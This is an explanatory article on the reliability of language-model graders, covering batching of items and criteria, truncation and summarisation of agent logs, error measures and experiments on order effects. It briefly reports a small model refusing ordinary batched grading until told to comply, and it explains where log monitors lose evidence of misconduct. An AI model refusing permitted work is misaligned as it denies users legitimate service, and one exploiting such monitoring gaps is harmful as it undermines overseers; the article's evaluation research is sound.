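# How reliable language-model graders are at high volume and with truncated context

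## How language models grade, and what volume and limited context change

A language-model grader, also called an LLM judge, is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT) that assigns a label or score to text or a record of actions. People use graders to mark exam answers, to decide whether a response on a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) is correct, to check whether a model refused a dangerous request, and to search the logs of AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as a web browser or command line. A grader can process far more text than human markers can, and at that scale the cost of running it becomes the constraint. Operators save money by putting many items or criteria into one prompt and by shortening long records. Both methods change what the grader reads or how much it must decide at once, so they may also change its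 errors.

### The grading prompt

Inspect, an open-source library for testing AI models from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes a typical grader. UK AISI's *Model Grading* describes a prompt with four parts: the question given to the tested model, the model's answer, a criterion, and instructions. The criterion can simply require the answer to name Paris as the capital of France. The instructions ask the grader to reason first and then end with "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect. An ordinary program searches the reply for the last such line and stores the letter as the verdict. If it finds none, it doesn't try again, and the item is left out of the average. If the operator doesn't specify a grader, the tested model grades its own answers.

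Many graders work from a rubric, which is a set of written criteria for grading an item. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) advise operators to define every point on a scale, with examples of what does and does not qualify. They also note that models sometimes cluster their scores at particular values. Rubrics used in practice are often less detailed. In one prompt from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the rubric has one line each on helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, and the grader must return a whole number from 0 to 100 with no explanation.

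A reference answer gives the grader something to check a response against. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends one for factual questions where the grader's knowledge may be poor. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) adds that a reference answer helps reduce variance and discourages a preference for wordy responses. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), the grader receives a rubric, a reference answer and one student's solution to a mathematics problem. It has to give partial credit, so a missing intermediate step matters as much as the final result.

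The prompt for grading an agent's log is much the same, with the log in place of the answer. Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner* describes such a grader in Scout, an open-source library for log analysis. In its two-message example log, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's WiFi and the assistant declines. Scout numbers the messages and asks the grader whether the assistant refused. The grader must explain its answer, citing message numbers, and then end with the line "ANSWER: yes" or "ANSWER: no". The citations are useful, since Dubois and colleagues warn that graders sometimes claim to have found content that is plainly absent.

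Both libraries leave material out by default. Scout removes system messages, which contain the agent's standing instructions. Inspect gives the grader the original question and the final answer but not the conversation between them, unless the operator asks for it. A grader can therefore lack the decisive passage even when the transcript has not been shortened.

All these prompts score one item at a time. Asking the grader which of two responses is better works better on some material. *SoK* (2026), a survey of legal grading, describes an experiment in which attorneys recovered the order of the quality levels almost perfectly when they compared legal answers in pairs, but barely recovered it when they scored answers with a rubric. A grader built on GPT-5.4 also tracked the attorneys' orderings better in pairs. But pairwise graders tend to favour a response for its position or length, and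 Dubois and colleagues consider the position effect harder to control than the miscalibration of single scores. Comparison also scales badly, because a thousand answers need only a thousand scores but form 499,500 pairs. And the better of two answers may still be wrong, so a ranking is a poor substitute for a mark or a pass rate. Most of what follows therefore concerns scoring single items.

### Three meanings of high volume

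In the simplest case, high volume means many separate calls, each with one item in its own prompt. Anthropic accepts up to 100,000 requests in one batch and handles each independently (*Batch processing*), at a 50% discount (*Message Batches API*). Despite the name "batch", no item shares a prompt with another, and Hilbig (2026), in *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, distinguishes this service from prompts that hold several items. Separate calls don't change the grader's task, but the number of errors grows with the number of calls. A grader that wrongly flags 5% of sound answers will flag 5,000 out of 100,000 sound answers.

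An in-context batch puts several items in one prompt, and the grader returns one verdict for each. The number of items is the batch size. Batched grading is usually compared with single-item grading, which puts one item in each prompt. Batching can undermine separability, the property that an item's verdict does not depend on the other items in the prompt or on its place among them. The grader can also return the wrong number of verdicts or put them in the wrong order. If a bare list of labels comes back one short, nobody can tell which item the grader skipped.

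The third meaning is many criteria in one call, where the grader reads an item once and answers several questions about it. In an example from Scout's documentation, the grader determines in a single call whether a faulty test environment kept the agent from succeeding and how many tool errors the agent encountered. The grader then has to divide its attention among criteria rather than items.

Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, show how much the last two can save. Labeling 100,000 texts on four variables takes 400,000 calls with one text and one variable per prompt. Asking for all four variables at once cuts that to 100,000 calls, putting 25 texts in each prompt, one variable at a time, cuts it to 16,000, and doing both cuts it to 4,000. For tweets and a mid-priced model, they estimate that the bill falls from about $337 to under $50.

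The bill falls less steeply than the number of calls because providers charge by the amount of text, and the model still has to read every item and write every verdict. Batching saves only on the instructions, which the items in a prompt share. *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (2026) measured this on AGNews, a set of news items for sorting by topic, where the instructions made up 59.5% of the cost at one item per prompt and 8.4% at 16. Those figures imply that the total cost fell by about 56%, and that no batch size could have saved more than 59.5%. Asking for several criteria at once saves on the item, since the operator sends it once instead of once per criterion. Batching therefore brings most of the savings for short tweets under a long codebook. It would save almost nothing for an agent log of 100,000 tokens under a half-page rubric, where it is tempting to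 add criteria instead. The loss of accuracy depends on the model and the task, though Pipal and colleagues found it small for most of their models up to 100 tweets per prompt.

### The context window and the places where text is lost

Language models process text in tokens, short strings of characters that are often a word or part of one. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once, including its reply. According to OpenAI's *Conversation state*, input, output and the model's private reasoning all count toward this limit. Most of Anthropic's current models have windows of a million tokens, and the others have 200,000, according to its *Context windows*. Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages.

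An exam answer fits easily into such a window, but agent logs may not. Meridian Labs' *Multi Agent* mentions coding sessions in which an agent and its helpers consume tens of millions of tokens. Even when a text fits, the model may read it poorly, since Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows. Operators may therefore shorten a record long before it reaches the limit, both to save money and to improve grading quality.

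Truncation means cutting part of a text so that it fits a limit. The crudest form drops one end of the record. *Module*, OpenAI's reference entry for its truncation setting, lists two options for input that exceeds the context window. By default the request fails with an error, and under "auto" the service drops items from the beginning of the conversation until the rest fits. An error alerts the operator to the problem, whereas after a silent cut the grader returns an ordinary-looking verdict on what remains. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a user reported that "auto" cut anything above roughly 75,000 tokens to about 72,000, far below the models' windows. This is a single report, and OpenAI may since have changed the behaviour, but few people running graders would have noticed it. It also matters which end is dropped, because a log usually begins with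 the task and ends with the outcome.

Other cuts fall inside the record. A tool output is whatever a program returns to the agent, such as the contents of a file or the results of a test run, and it can be very long. The agent software of Pydantic, a company that makes programming tools, can shorten an output to its beginning, its end, or, by default, both ends without the middle. Inspect has a mode that clears old tool results entirely. By default, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*, this mode keeps the results of the three most recent tool uses and only the agent's requests for older ones, so a reader can see that the agent ran an older test but not how it came out.

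A summary can also replace the original text. Inspect can have a model summarize the earlier conversation, using a default prompt that lists the task, the current state, important discoveries, next steps and context worth preserving. This list suits an agent that has to continue working, but not a grader looking for misconduct, because a forbidden shortcut or a false claim doesn't clearly fit any of its categories. Inspect shortens only the agent's input and keeps the full history, so the grader can still be given what the summary omits. Scout joins the stretches before and after a summary by default, but an operator can choose to grade only the last stretch.

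In other cases the text is missing because the graded model never wrote it. Models have a limit on output as well as on input, and a response that reaches the output limit stops, perhaps halfway through a proof. The grader receives everything the model wrote, so a larger context window for the grader would not help. Whoever designs the test has to decide whether such a response counts as wrong or as missing. The grader's own reply also has an output limit, and the reply gets longer with every item and criterion that needs a verdict and a reason.

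Operators can split a long log instead of truncating it. Scout divides the log into segments of at most 80% of the grader's available context, asks the grader the same question about each, and combines the answers. It answers a yes-or-no question "yes" if any segment gets a "yes", averages numbers across segments, and chooses labels by majority. Every message reaches the grader, but never all in one call. Dubois and colleagues recommend splitting long logs, but point out that detecting some faults, such as an inconsistency between distant parts of a conversation, requires the full context.

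### Measuring a grader's errors

An invented example helps define the usual measures. A grader checks 1,000 items, of which 100 are faulty and 900 are sound according to trustworthy human labels. It flags 80 of the faulty items and 45 of the sound ones. A faulty item counts as a positive.

| | Grader flags the item | Grader passes the item | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound | 45 | 855 | 900 |
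| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of real positives (faulty items) that the grader labels correctly, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The true negative rate is the share of real negatives (sound items) that it labels correctly, here 855 of 900, or 95%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are faulty, here 80 of 125, or 64%. The grader wrongly flags only one sound item in twenty, but sound items outnumber faulty ones nine to one, so more than a third of its flags are false alarms. Some studies report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is about 0.71 here.

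Grader and human labels agree on 80 + 855 items, or 93.5%. That sounds impressive until one considers a grader that flags nothing at all, which agrees on 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond what the two raters' label frequencies would give by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the human labels, 10% of the items are faulty, and the grader flags 12.5%. If the two sets of labels were independent, both would mark 1.25% of items as faulty (0.10 × 0.125) and 78.75% as sound (0.90 × 0.875), so they would agree on 80% by chance. With observed agreement of 93.5%, kappa is (0.935 − 0.80) / 0.20, or about 0.68. For the grader that flags nothing, chance agreement and observed agreement are both 90%, so kappa is 0. The two human coders who labeled the tweets used by Pipal and colleagues reached kappas between 0.63 and 0.88,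 depending on the variable.

These numbers apply to a particular mix of items. If half of the 1,000 items were faulty and both rates stayed the same, precision would rise to 94% and kappa to 0.75, while agreement would fall to 87.5%. Precision falls when faults are rarer, which is a common difficulty for graders in daily use. Readers can learn little about how many faults a grader misses from a study that reports agreement alone, without the share of faulty items.

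The table also assumes that every item receives a verdict. Hilbig counts a reply as unusable if the program cannot parse it, if it has the wrong structure, or if it contains a label outside the permitted set. Accuracy is computed only over the usable replies. This hardly mattered with one item per prompt, because only 95 of 147,825 replies were unusable. Where failures are frequent and occur on the harder items, the measured accuracy will be too high, so the failure rate should be reported with it.

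Splitting a log into segments also changes the error rates. Suppose the grader passes a sound segment 95% of the time, and a log fails if any segment is flagged. If the errors are independent, a sound log with ten segments passes with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%. The grader then wrongly flags about 40% of sound logs instead of 5%.

Researchers study grader error in several ways. Controlled experiments vary the number of items, the number of criteria or the amount of input and measure how the verdicts change. Audits of labels and reading logs look for shortcuts. Repeated runs test whether a grader gives the same verdict twice, and comparisons with human markers test whether people would reach the same verdicts. Records from daily use show how graders perform on the cases they receive in practice.

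## Experiments with many items in one prompt

Two experiments from 2026 measured different effects of in-context batches. Pipal and colleagues varied the batch size from 1 to 1,000, measured how many labels were right, and concluded that 25 to 100 tweets per prompt are safe for most current models. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, moved the same items between random batches of 25 to measure whether each item kept its label, and up to 22% of the decisions changed. Both results can be true because a grader can get the same number of items right in two runs without getting the same items right.

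### Accuracy as the batch grows

Pipal and colleagues used 3,962 tweets about content moderation. Human coders had already labelled them for relevance, for whether they present moderation as a problem or a solution, for their stance on Section 230 (a US law on the liability of online platforms) and for topic. Eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba coded the tweets at nine batch sizes. For six of the models, accuracy with 100 tweets per prompt was within 2 points of accuracy with one. At batch sizes up to 1,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most 1.1 points, while the Google and Alibaba models lost 3 to 4 points by 1,000.

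The other two, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, are reasoning models, which generate hidden reasoning before they answer. They lost 27 to 36 points at 250 or more tweets per prompt. Many of their replies at those sizes could not be parsed, so part of the loss may come from missing labels rather than wrong ones. None of the other six models had more than 1.5% unparseable output at any size. GPT-5-nano's performance began to fall at five tweets per prompt, and it refused some of the large batches until the researchers added an instruction to comply.

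A similar limit appeared when four models screened 790 references for a medical review in *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* (Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues, 2026). *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026) reports that GPT-5-mini's performance in that experiment held steady up to batches of about 150 to 200 and then got sharply worse. Very small models can fail at much smaller batch sizes. When Xie and Alanwar asked Qwen3-0.6B for 6,000 verdicts in batches of 25, it returned 674 valid ones, and they dropped the model. For the five models in their main experiment, at most 13 of 2,000 items lacked a verdict in any condition.

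Missing verdicts are easy to catch because operators can count them without human labels. They are easier to catch when the reply pairs each verdict with an item's identifier, as in Xie and Alanwar's prompts, than when it is a bare list of labels, as Pipal and colleagues requested.

In Pipal and colleagues' experiment, several models assigned topics to tweets more accurately in larger batches, perhaps because seeing other tweets helped them distinguish the topics. Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026), in *Navigating the Prompt Space*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash sort the titles of US congressional bills into policy topics, using five batch sizes and eight versions of the prompt. In more than half of the configurations, some larger batch was more accurate than one title per prompt. This is weak evidence for batching, because if batch size made no difference, one title per prompt would be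 the most accurate only about one time in five. But it suggests that single-item grading has no general advantage in accuracy on this task. Performance fell noticeably in batches of 1,000 titles, mainly for GPT-4o.

Pipal and colleagues shuffled their tweets once and ran each condition once, so each tweet had only one set of neighbours at a given batch size. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether different neighbours would have changed a tweet's label. Stable accuracy doesn't show that individual labels were stable either. On relevance, a yes-or-no label, every non-OpenAI model stayed above 83% accuracy at all batch sizes. But two runs with 17% errors each could disagree on no tweets, if they made the same mistakes, or on 34% of them, if they shared none.

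### The same items in different batches

Xie and Alanwar directly tested whether verdicts are separable, meaning that changing an item's context never changes its verdict. They define context as the item's slot (its position in the prompt), its membership (which other items share the prompt) and the order of those other items. They divided 2,000 items at random into batches of 25, had a model grade them, and repeated this with new random divisions. If an item passes in a share p of its possible contexts, its verdicts in two independent divisions differ with probability 2p(1 − p). For an item that passes in 90% of contexts, the two verdicts therefore differ 18% of the time.

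In three tasks, the models rated social-media comments for harm on five levels, graded short science answers as incorrect, partial or correct, and guessed the star ratings of Yelp reviews. Each task had a cut-off that turned these verdicts into yes-or-no decisions. The five main models have 4 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and anyone can download them. They always chose the most probable next token, so their replies had no deliberate randomness.

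One short-answer question asked how an organism's range of tolerance relates to its optimum condition. The reference answer places the optimum within the range. A student wrote the same thing in slightly odd English, and the human marker accepted it. When the answer was alone in the prompt, Qwen3-4B graded it correct with a probability of 0.97. When it was item 14 of a random batch, the model gave it only partial credit, with a probability that rounds to 1.00. It got partial credit again in a second batch and full credit in a third. The grade therefore depended on which other answers were in the prompt and on the answer's position among them, and the model's confidence did not indicate that the grade was unstable.

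Small changes to a prompt can change verdicts even when the batches stay the same, so Xie and Alanwar also measured baselines with unchanged batches. One baseline renamed the keys that identify the items, from "c0" to "m0" and so on, and another reworded the instruction. A third repeated the same prompts one at a time instead of in parallel, which exposes rounding differences in the hardware. These differences alone changed 0.5% to 2.1% of decisions on harm and short answers. The table compares new random batches with the largest baseline for each model.

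| Task and model size | Decisions changed by new batches | Decisions changed by largest baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Harm, 4–9 billion parameters | 13.0–16.2% | 4.4–6.5% |
| Short answers, 4–9 billion | 10.7–21.7% | 4.2–8.4% |
| Star ratings, 4–9 billion | 2.9–3.9% | 1.3–2.2% |
| Harm, 14–32 billion | 8.4–14.6% | 2.6–5.5% |
| Short answers, 14–32 billion | 5.9–10.6% | 1.8–4.7% |

On harm and short answers, new batches changed roughly two to four times as many decisions as the largest baseline. The prompt for short answers told the model that each answer "is graded on its own", but the other answers in the batch evidently still affected the grading. Star ratings were much more stable. New batches changed the written rating of 16% to 21% of the reviews, but most of those changes were between neighbouring ratings on the same side of the cut-off.

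Using smaller batches helped only modestly. With five items per prompt, 9% to 16% of decisions on harm and short answers differed from single-item grading, compared with 12% to 23% with fifty. Regrading only the doubtful items can't solve the problem either, because decisions on items that a model had graded confidently on their own still changed between batches 6% to 21% of the time.

### Why accuracy hides the changes

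Xie and Alanwar measured accuracy by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means random guessing and 1 means perfect separation. For the five main models on harm and short answers, grading in batches changed AUROC by between −0.033 and +0.010 compared with grading items singly. Most people validating a grader would accept a change of that size.

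The reason is simple arithmetic. Let e_A and e_B be the error rates of two runs on a yes-or-no decision, and let e_AB be the share of items that both runs get wrong. The runs disagree exactly where one of them is wrong and the other is right, so

flip rate = e_A + e_B − 2e_AB.

If two runs each get 25% of the items wrong, and 20% of the items are wrong in both runs, their accuracy is identical but 10% of their decisions differ.

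AUROC also doesn't reflect the grader's threshold for flagging a comment. On harm, Gemma-4's AUROC rose slightly in batches, from 0.827 to 0.835, but the share of comments it flagged fell from 49% to 31%. An operator who reports the share of harmful comments might mistake this for a real drop. Batching doesn't always lower the share flagged. In an earlier run on an overlapping sample, Gemma-4 flagged 58% of the comments targeting a race in single-item grading and 35% in batches, while GLM-4's share rose from 49% to 55%.

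Hida and colleagues found a comparable gap between totals and individual decisions when models used titles and abstracts to decide which studies to include in five software engineering literature reviews. When the models screened studies in batches of 20 instead of one at a time, Llama-3.3-70B changed 5.6% to 26.7% of its decisions, depending on the review, and GPT-5-mini changed 1.3% to 14.0%. In one review, batching raised Llama's F2 score, which combines precision and recall but gives more weight to recall, from 0.37 to 0.46, even though 85 decisions got worse and only 29 got better. The batched model included 101 studies it had previously excluded, of which 29 were relevant. Reviewers who are anxious not to miss relevant studies may accept the extra irrelevant ones, but they can't see this trade-off from the F2 score alone.

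In the four reviews where fewer than a fifth of the studies were relevant, batching raised the share of studies Llama included by 3.5 to 10.5 percentage points. In the other review, where 53% were relevant, batching lowered it by 25.3 points. Llama may drift towards including a middling share of each batch, regardless of how many studies in it are relevant. However, only one review was balanced, and GPT-5-mini showed no such pattern across the others. Hida and colleagues didn't compare two different batches of the same size, and their prompts for one study and for 20 differ in structure, so the prompt's format may have caused some of the flips. Random noise is less likely to explain Llama's flips, since adding a sentence to its batch prompts about the expected share of relevant studies changed none of its 6,642 decisions.

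### How neighbours affect a verdict

A language model writes its reply from left to right, and each token depends on everything before it. In a batch with texts x = (x₁, …, x_k), the probability of the verdicts y₁ to y_k is therefore

P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_k | x, y₁, …, y_(k−1)).

When the model grades the twelfth of 25 items, its input includes the texts of the other 24 and the eleven verdicts it has already written. The other items can affect its verdict through their texts (the text channel) and through the earlier verdicts (the verdict channel), because nothing in the architecture makes the model ignore either.

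To test the channels, Xie and Alanwar placed a target item among 24 neighbours, stopped the model's reply just before the target's verdict, changed part of what came before and read the new probabilities. Without any edit, this procedure reproduced the original verdict in 97.8% to 99.5% of cases on harm and short answers. Replacing only the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of the target decisions, and replacing only the neighbours' texts changed 9% to 26%.

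Part of the effect probably arises because such swaps leave verdicts that no longer fit the texts. Replacing texts and verdicts together, so that they matched again, changed fewer decisions than either swap alone for seven of the ten combinations of model and task. But it still changed 9% to 22% of decisions. The size of the effect also depended on what the earlier verdicts were. Lowering them by one level changed 8% to 54% of the target decisions, while replacing them with the verdicts that the model gave the same neighbours in single-item grading changed only 2% to 12%.

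The model writes the first item's verdict before any other, so comparing that item with later ones helps test, without any editing, whether earlier verdicts affect later ones. When Xie and Alanwar kept an item in place and shuffled most of the others, 4.0% of decisions changed for items in the first slot, compared with about 10% to 12% in the other slots they tested. This is consistent with a strong effect of earlier verdicts, though the text of neighbouring items can still affect the first verdict.

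### Order, slot and membership

Randomly dividing the items into new batches changes an item's slot, its neighbours and their order all at once. To separate these effects, Xie and Alanwar also graded batches in which only some of these had changed. A completely new division changed 13.1% of Qwen3-4B's decisions on harm. Putting the same 25 comments in a new order changed 12.3%, so 0.8 points come from which comments share a batch, averaged over all orders and slots. Keeping a comment in its slot but giving it new neighbours changed 12.4%, so 0.7 points come from the slot. Most of the rest comes from the order of the neighbours, and a small part comes from the same neighbours having different effects in different slots.

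Across the five models, the order of items in the prompt accounted for 62% to 80% of the flips on harm and short answers, and which items were grouped together accounted for at most 14%. Much of the instability would therefore remain if an operator always grouped the same items but let their order vary. Fixing the order as well would make the verdicts reproducible, but the chosen order would be arbitrary, so the student in the example could get the same wrong mark every time.

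### The square-root rule

A small influence from the context can change surprisingly many decisions. Xie and Alanwar explain this with a threshold model, in which the grader gives each item a hidden score and decides "yes" if the score exceeds a threshold h. The score depends on both the item and its context. Scores are scaled to have a total variance of 1, and D is the part of that variance that comes from the context. An item's scores in two independent contexts then have correlation 1 − D. The model assumes that these two scores are jointly normal, which means they follow a two-dimensional bell curve.

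The flip rate is easiest to derive with the threshold at the median, where half the decisions are "yes". Picture an arrow that points in a random direction in a plane, and two lines that cross at an angle θ with cos θ = 1 − D. The arrow's projections onto the two lines behave like the two scores. The decisions differ when one projection is positive and the other negative, which happens when the arrow points into either of two wedges of angle θ. The wedges take up 2θ of the full circle of 2π, so

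flip rate = θ/π = arccos(1 − D)/π.

For small angles cos θ is about 1 − θ²/2, so D is about θ²/2 and θ is about √(2D). The flip rate is therefore roughly √(2D)/π, which grows with the square root of the variance that the context contributes. About 4.5% of decisions flip if the context supplies 1% of the variance, and 14.4% flip if it supplies 10%. If the threshold is away from the median, fewer items lie near it, and the flip rate is multiplied by about e^(−h²/2), which is 0.44 when the grader says "yes" to 10% of the items.

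The number of flipped items grows roughly with the square root of the variance because a shift in score can flip only those items that are closer to the threshold than the size of the shift. Doubling the typical shift quadruples the variance but only about doubles the number of items close enough to flip.

AUROC falls much more slowly, roughly in proportion to D. Suppose a grader has an AUROC of 0.80 when its scores are averaged over many contexts, and context accounts for 10% of the variance among items with the same human label. The formula in *Judged in Company* then gives an AUROC of about 0.79 for a single batch, while one decision in seven flips if the threshold is at the median score.

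The model assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which real scores may not, and that context matters equally for every item. It still predicted patterns that Xie and Alanwar had not fitted it to. Across six batches, between 24.5% and 49.9% of items received mixed decisions, and the model's predictions of this share were off by 0.4 percentage points on average. Across fifteen batches, it predicted a share 1.8 points too low, which suggests that some items are more sensitive to their neighbours than others.

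### The case for batching

For some tasks, the other items in the prompt give the grader useful information. In *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking*, Korikov, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3 and Amazon Nova Pro score how well passages answered a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. They compared scoring one passage per prompt with scoring batches of various sizes. They also repeated the calls up to 15 times, shuffled the passages between calls in some versions, and averaged the scores.

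Batching brought little improvement with a single call per passage. On legal searches with 30 passages, GPT-4o's area under the precision–recall curve (a measure suited to tasks with few positives) was 32% with one passage per prompt and 30% with all 30 shuffled into one prompt. With 15 calls per passage, it rose to 41% for single passages and 45% for shuffled batches. Shuffling gives a passage a new context on each call, so averaging can cancel some of the effects of any one arrangement, while a passage graded alone gets the same prompt every time. Shuffled batches gave the best 15-call results for all three models on all three datasets.

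Achieving that gain takes more input tokens than grading each passage once. GPT-4o's prompts averaged 469 input tokens with one legal passage and 8,455 with 30. Grading 30 passages once each in separate prompts therefore takes about 14,000 tokens, while grading 15 batches of all 30 takes about 127,000, nine times as many. When each passage is graded equally often, batching uses about 40% fewer input tokens than separate prompts. A batch of 30 also took 2 to 6 seconds, compared with 34 to 58 seconds for 30 separate calls made one after another.

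When Korikov and colleagues put 90 passages in one prompt, the models gave relevant and irrelevant passages near the end of the list almost the same scores. Splitting the passages into batches of 30 restored most of the difference.

A search engine has to choose among passages, so comparing them is part of judging relevance, whereas a student's mark or a harm label is supposed to depend only on the answer or comment itself. Even in search, rankings of similar overall quality can lead to different choices. In *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026), five trained scorers were almost equally good at ranking passages, yet after a reordering the sets of passages that passed a score threshold overlapped by only 0.66 to 0.84.

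### Voting, retraining and single-item grading

If most flips come from order and slot, an obvious remedy is to grade each batch in several orders and take the majority decision, as an earlier method called BatchPrompt does. Xie and Alanwar graded the batches of two random divisions in nine orders each and compared the majority decisions. Voting over three orders left 71% to 76% of the flips between the divisions, five orders left 60% to 69%, and nine left 52% to 60%. Nine orders also cost nine times as much as one, which more than cancels a saving of 80%.

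Adding votes reduces flips slowly, partly because the number of flips is roughly proportional to the square root of the variance from the context. Averaging scores over nine independent contexts cuts that variance to a ninth, but the flips only to about a third. A majority vote does worse than averaging because it treats a narrow pass and a clear pass alike. Voting over reorderings also cannot remove the effect of which items share a prompt, because every reordering keeps the same items together. Under the threshold model, 4.5% to 8.9% of the items would still flip after any number of reorderings.

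Operators can instead take a majority vote over independent batches, which also changes each item's neighbours. With one batch, 10.9% to 19.8% of decisions differed from single-item grading. With a majority vote over fifteen batches, 8.4% to 17.8% still differed. If batching only added random noise around the single-item verdict, voting should have removed most of this disagreement. Xie and Alanwar then adjusted the threshold so that batched and single-item grading produced the same number of positive decisions, and 7.9% to 13.5% of decisions still differed. A general shift towards leniency or strictness therefore doesn't explain most of the disagreement.

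These results don't show that the single-item verdicts were more accurate. For four of the ten combinations of model and task, when the single-item verdict disagreed with the majority verdict from fifteen batches, the majority matched the human label more often than not. Single-item grading removes the influence of other people's answers, which is a reason to prefer it for exam marks even where accuracy is the same.

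It is also cheaper than it used to be, because providers offer prompt caching. The provider stores the processed instructions that many prompts share and charges less when a later prompt reuses them. Let S be the number of tokens in the shared instructions, L the number in an item, k the batch size and c the price of a cached token as a fraction of the normal input price. Ignoring output and the initial cost of filling the cache, the cost per item is

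- cS + L for single-item grading with cached instructions;
- S/k + L for a batch without caching.

Suppose the instructions have 2,000 tokens, each item has 100, and cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. Grading one item per prompt then costs the equivalent of 2,100 full-price tokens per item without caching and 300 with it. An uncached batch of 25 costs 180 per item. Caching alone therefore saves 94% as much as batching, and each item is still graded separately. It is also cheaper than uncached batches of fewer than ten items. Caching the instructions for the batch of 25 lowers its cost to 108 per item.

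The saving requires all the shared text to come before the item. Commercial providers also cache only instructions above a minimum length, between 512 and 4,096 tokens depending on the model. People who run a model on their own hardware can reuse instructions of any length with very little computation. They can also use an attention mask, which restricts the parts of the prompt the model can draw on, so that each verdict depends only on the instructions and its own item. The position numbers and keys must then be the same for every item, or an item's slot can still affect its verdict.

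Fine-tuning can also reduce the dependence on order. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* describes a method that penalizes a model for giving the same candidate different scores in different orders. This method preserved ranking quality and produced the most stable decisions among the trained scorers on all three tasks tested. No change to the prompt alone solved the problem. Fine-tuning does not fully solve it either, and it requires a model that the operator can train.

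### Untested models and tasks

The largest model in Xie and Alanwar's experiment has 32 billion parameters, and the results don't show that larger models consistently change fewer decisions. Gemma-4-31B changed fewer than its smaller relative, but Qwen3-32B changed about as many on harm (14.6%) as Qwen3-8B (15.5%). In an earlier experiment, they also tested one closed commercial model on two Chinese datasets of offensive and toxic language. With batches of 16, 9.2% and 10.7% of its decisions changed, compared with 1.7% and 1.5% between two runs of the same batches. That model answers for each item separately after reading the shared context, so the result isn't evidence about the verdict channel. For Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-5-mini, the only evidence is Hida and colleagues' comparison of batches with single items. The most capable models of 2026 may be far less sensitive. Reshuffling a few hundred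 items would show whether they are, which the accuracy studies can't do.

The items in these experiments were also short. None of Xie and Alanwar's exceeded 420 characters, and the tweets and bill titles were of similar length. This design has not been tested on essays, long mathematical solutions or agent logs, or with detailed mark schemes that have many possible scores. Xie and Alanwar's graders returned only digits, whereas many rubric prompts ask for an explanation first. Writing an explanation for each item might keep the model's attention on that item, or the added text might influence later verdicts.

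## Experiments with many criteria in one call

An operator can send a rubric with ten criteria to the grader in one call or in ten separate calls. In one call, earlier verdicts can influence later ones, as they can in a batch of items. But the criteria all apply to the same text, so an earlier verdict may help the grader with a later one as well as bias it.

Researchers seem to disagree about whether to grade each criterion in a separate call or all of them in one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, got more accurate verdicts from separate calls. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organization RAND, recommend one call with the whole rubric. Much of the conflict arises because the two teams compared different things. Small graders seem to apply checklists better one criterion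 at a time, while for larger graders the difference is smaller and less consistent.

### Checklists for medical and scientific answers

Zhang and colleagues studied graders that supply rewards for training other models. A model answers a medical or scientific question, and each question has its own rubric. One criterion might be that the answer tells an unconscious person to go to hospital. The grader explains and then decides whether the answer meets each criterion. Criteria have weights, which are negative for faults, and the reward is

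reward = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights).

Two graders, Qwen2.5-3B and the larger GPT-OSS-20B, judged answers from two models in two fields, for a total of eight settings. Grading the whole rubric in one call lowered accuracy in seven of the eight. It also lowered repeat agreement in seven, which means that five runs of the same prompt gave the same verdict less often. The effects on accuracy were smaller for GPT-OSS-20B.

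Qwen2.5-3B became more permissive. Its accuracy rose on criteria where the correct verdict favoured the answer (the true positive rate) and fell on criteria where it did not (the true negative rate). It marked a larger share of criteria as met throughout the rubric, with a bigger increase in the early and middle parts than near the end. Its explanations also supported its verdicts less often, according to a larger model that checked them.

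The number of criteria per call may not be the only cause. The prompt for a single criterion includes three worked examples, and the criterion is not met in any of them. The prompt for the whole rubric instead has a sample reply in which two of three criteria are met. A small model that imitates its examples could be more permissive with the whole-rubric prompt even if the number of criteria had no effect. The criteria also stayed in their original order, so the effect of position may partly reflect which kinds of criteria rubric writers put first.

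The gold labels came from a majority vote of three stronger models, GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, so "accuracy" here means agreement with those models, which can differ from agreement with people. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* that automated graders agreed more with one another than with human labels on criteria with several levels. The result on repeat agreement doesn't depend on the gold labels.

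Zhang and colleagues also trained models on the verdicts. Their method has the model write eight answers to a question and reinforces those the grader rewards more than the others. If all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question. When Qwen2.5-3B graded science answers, putting the whole rubric in one call raised the share of such questions from 4.7% to 25.3% for one trained model and from 2.6% to 33.8% for the other. When GPT-OSS-20B was the grader, the share never rose by more than 3.3 percentage points.

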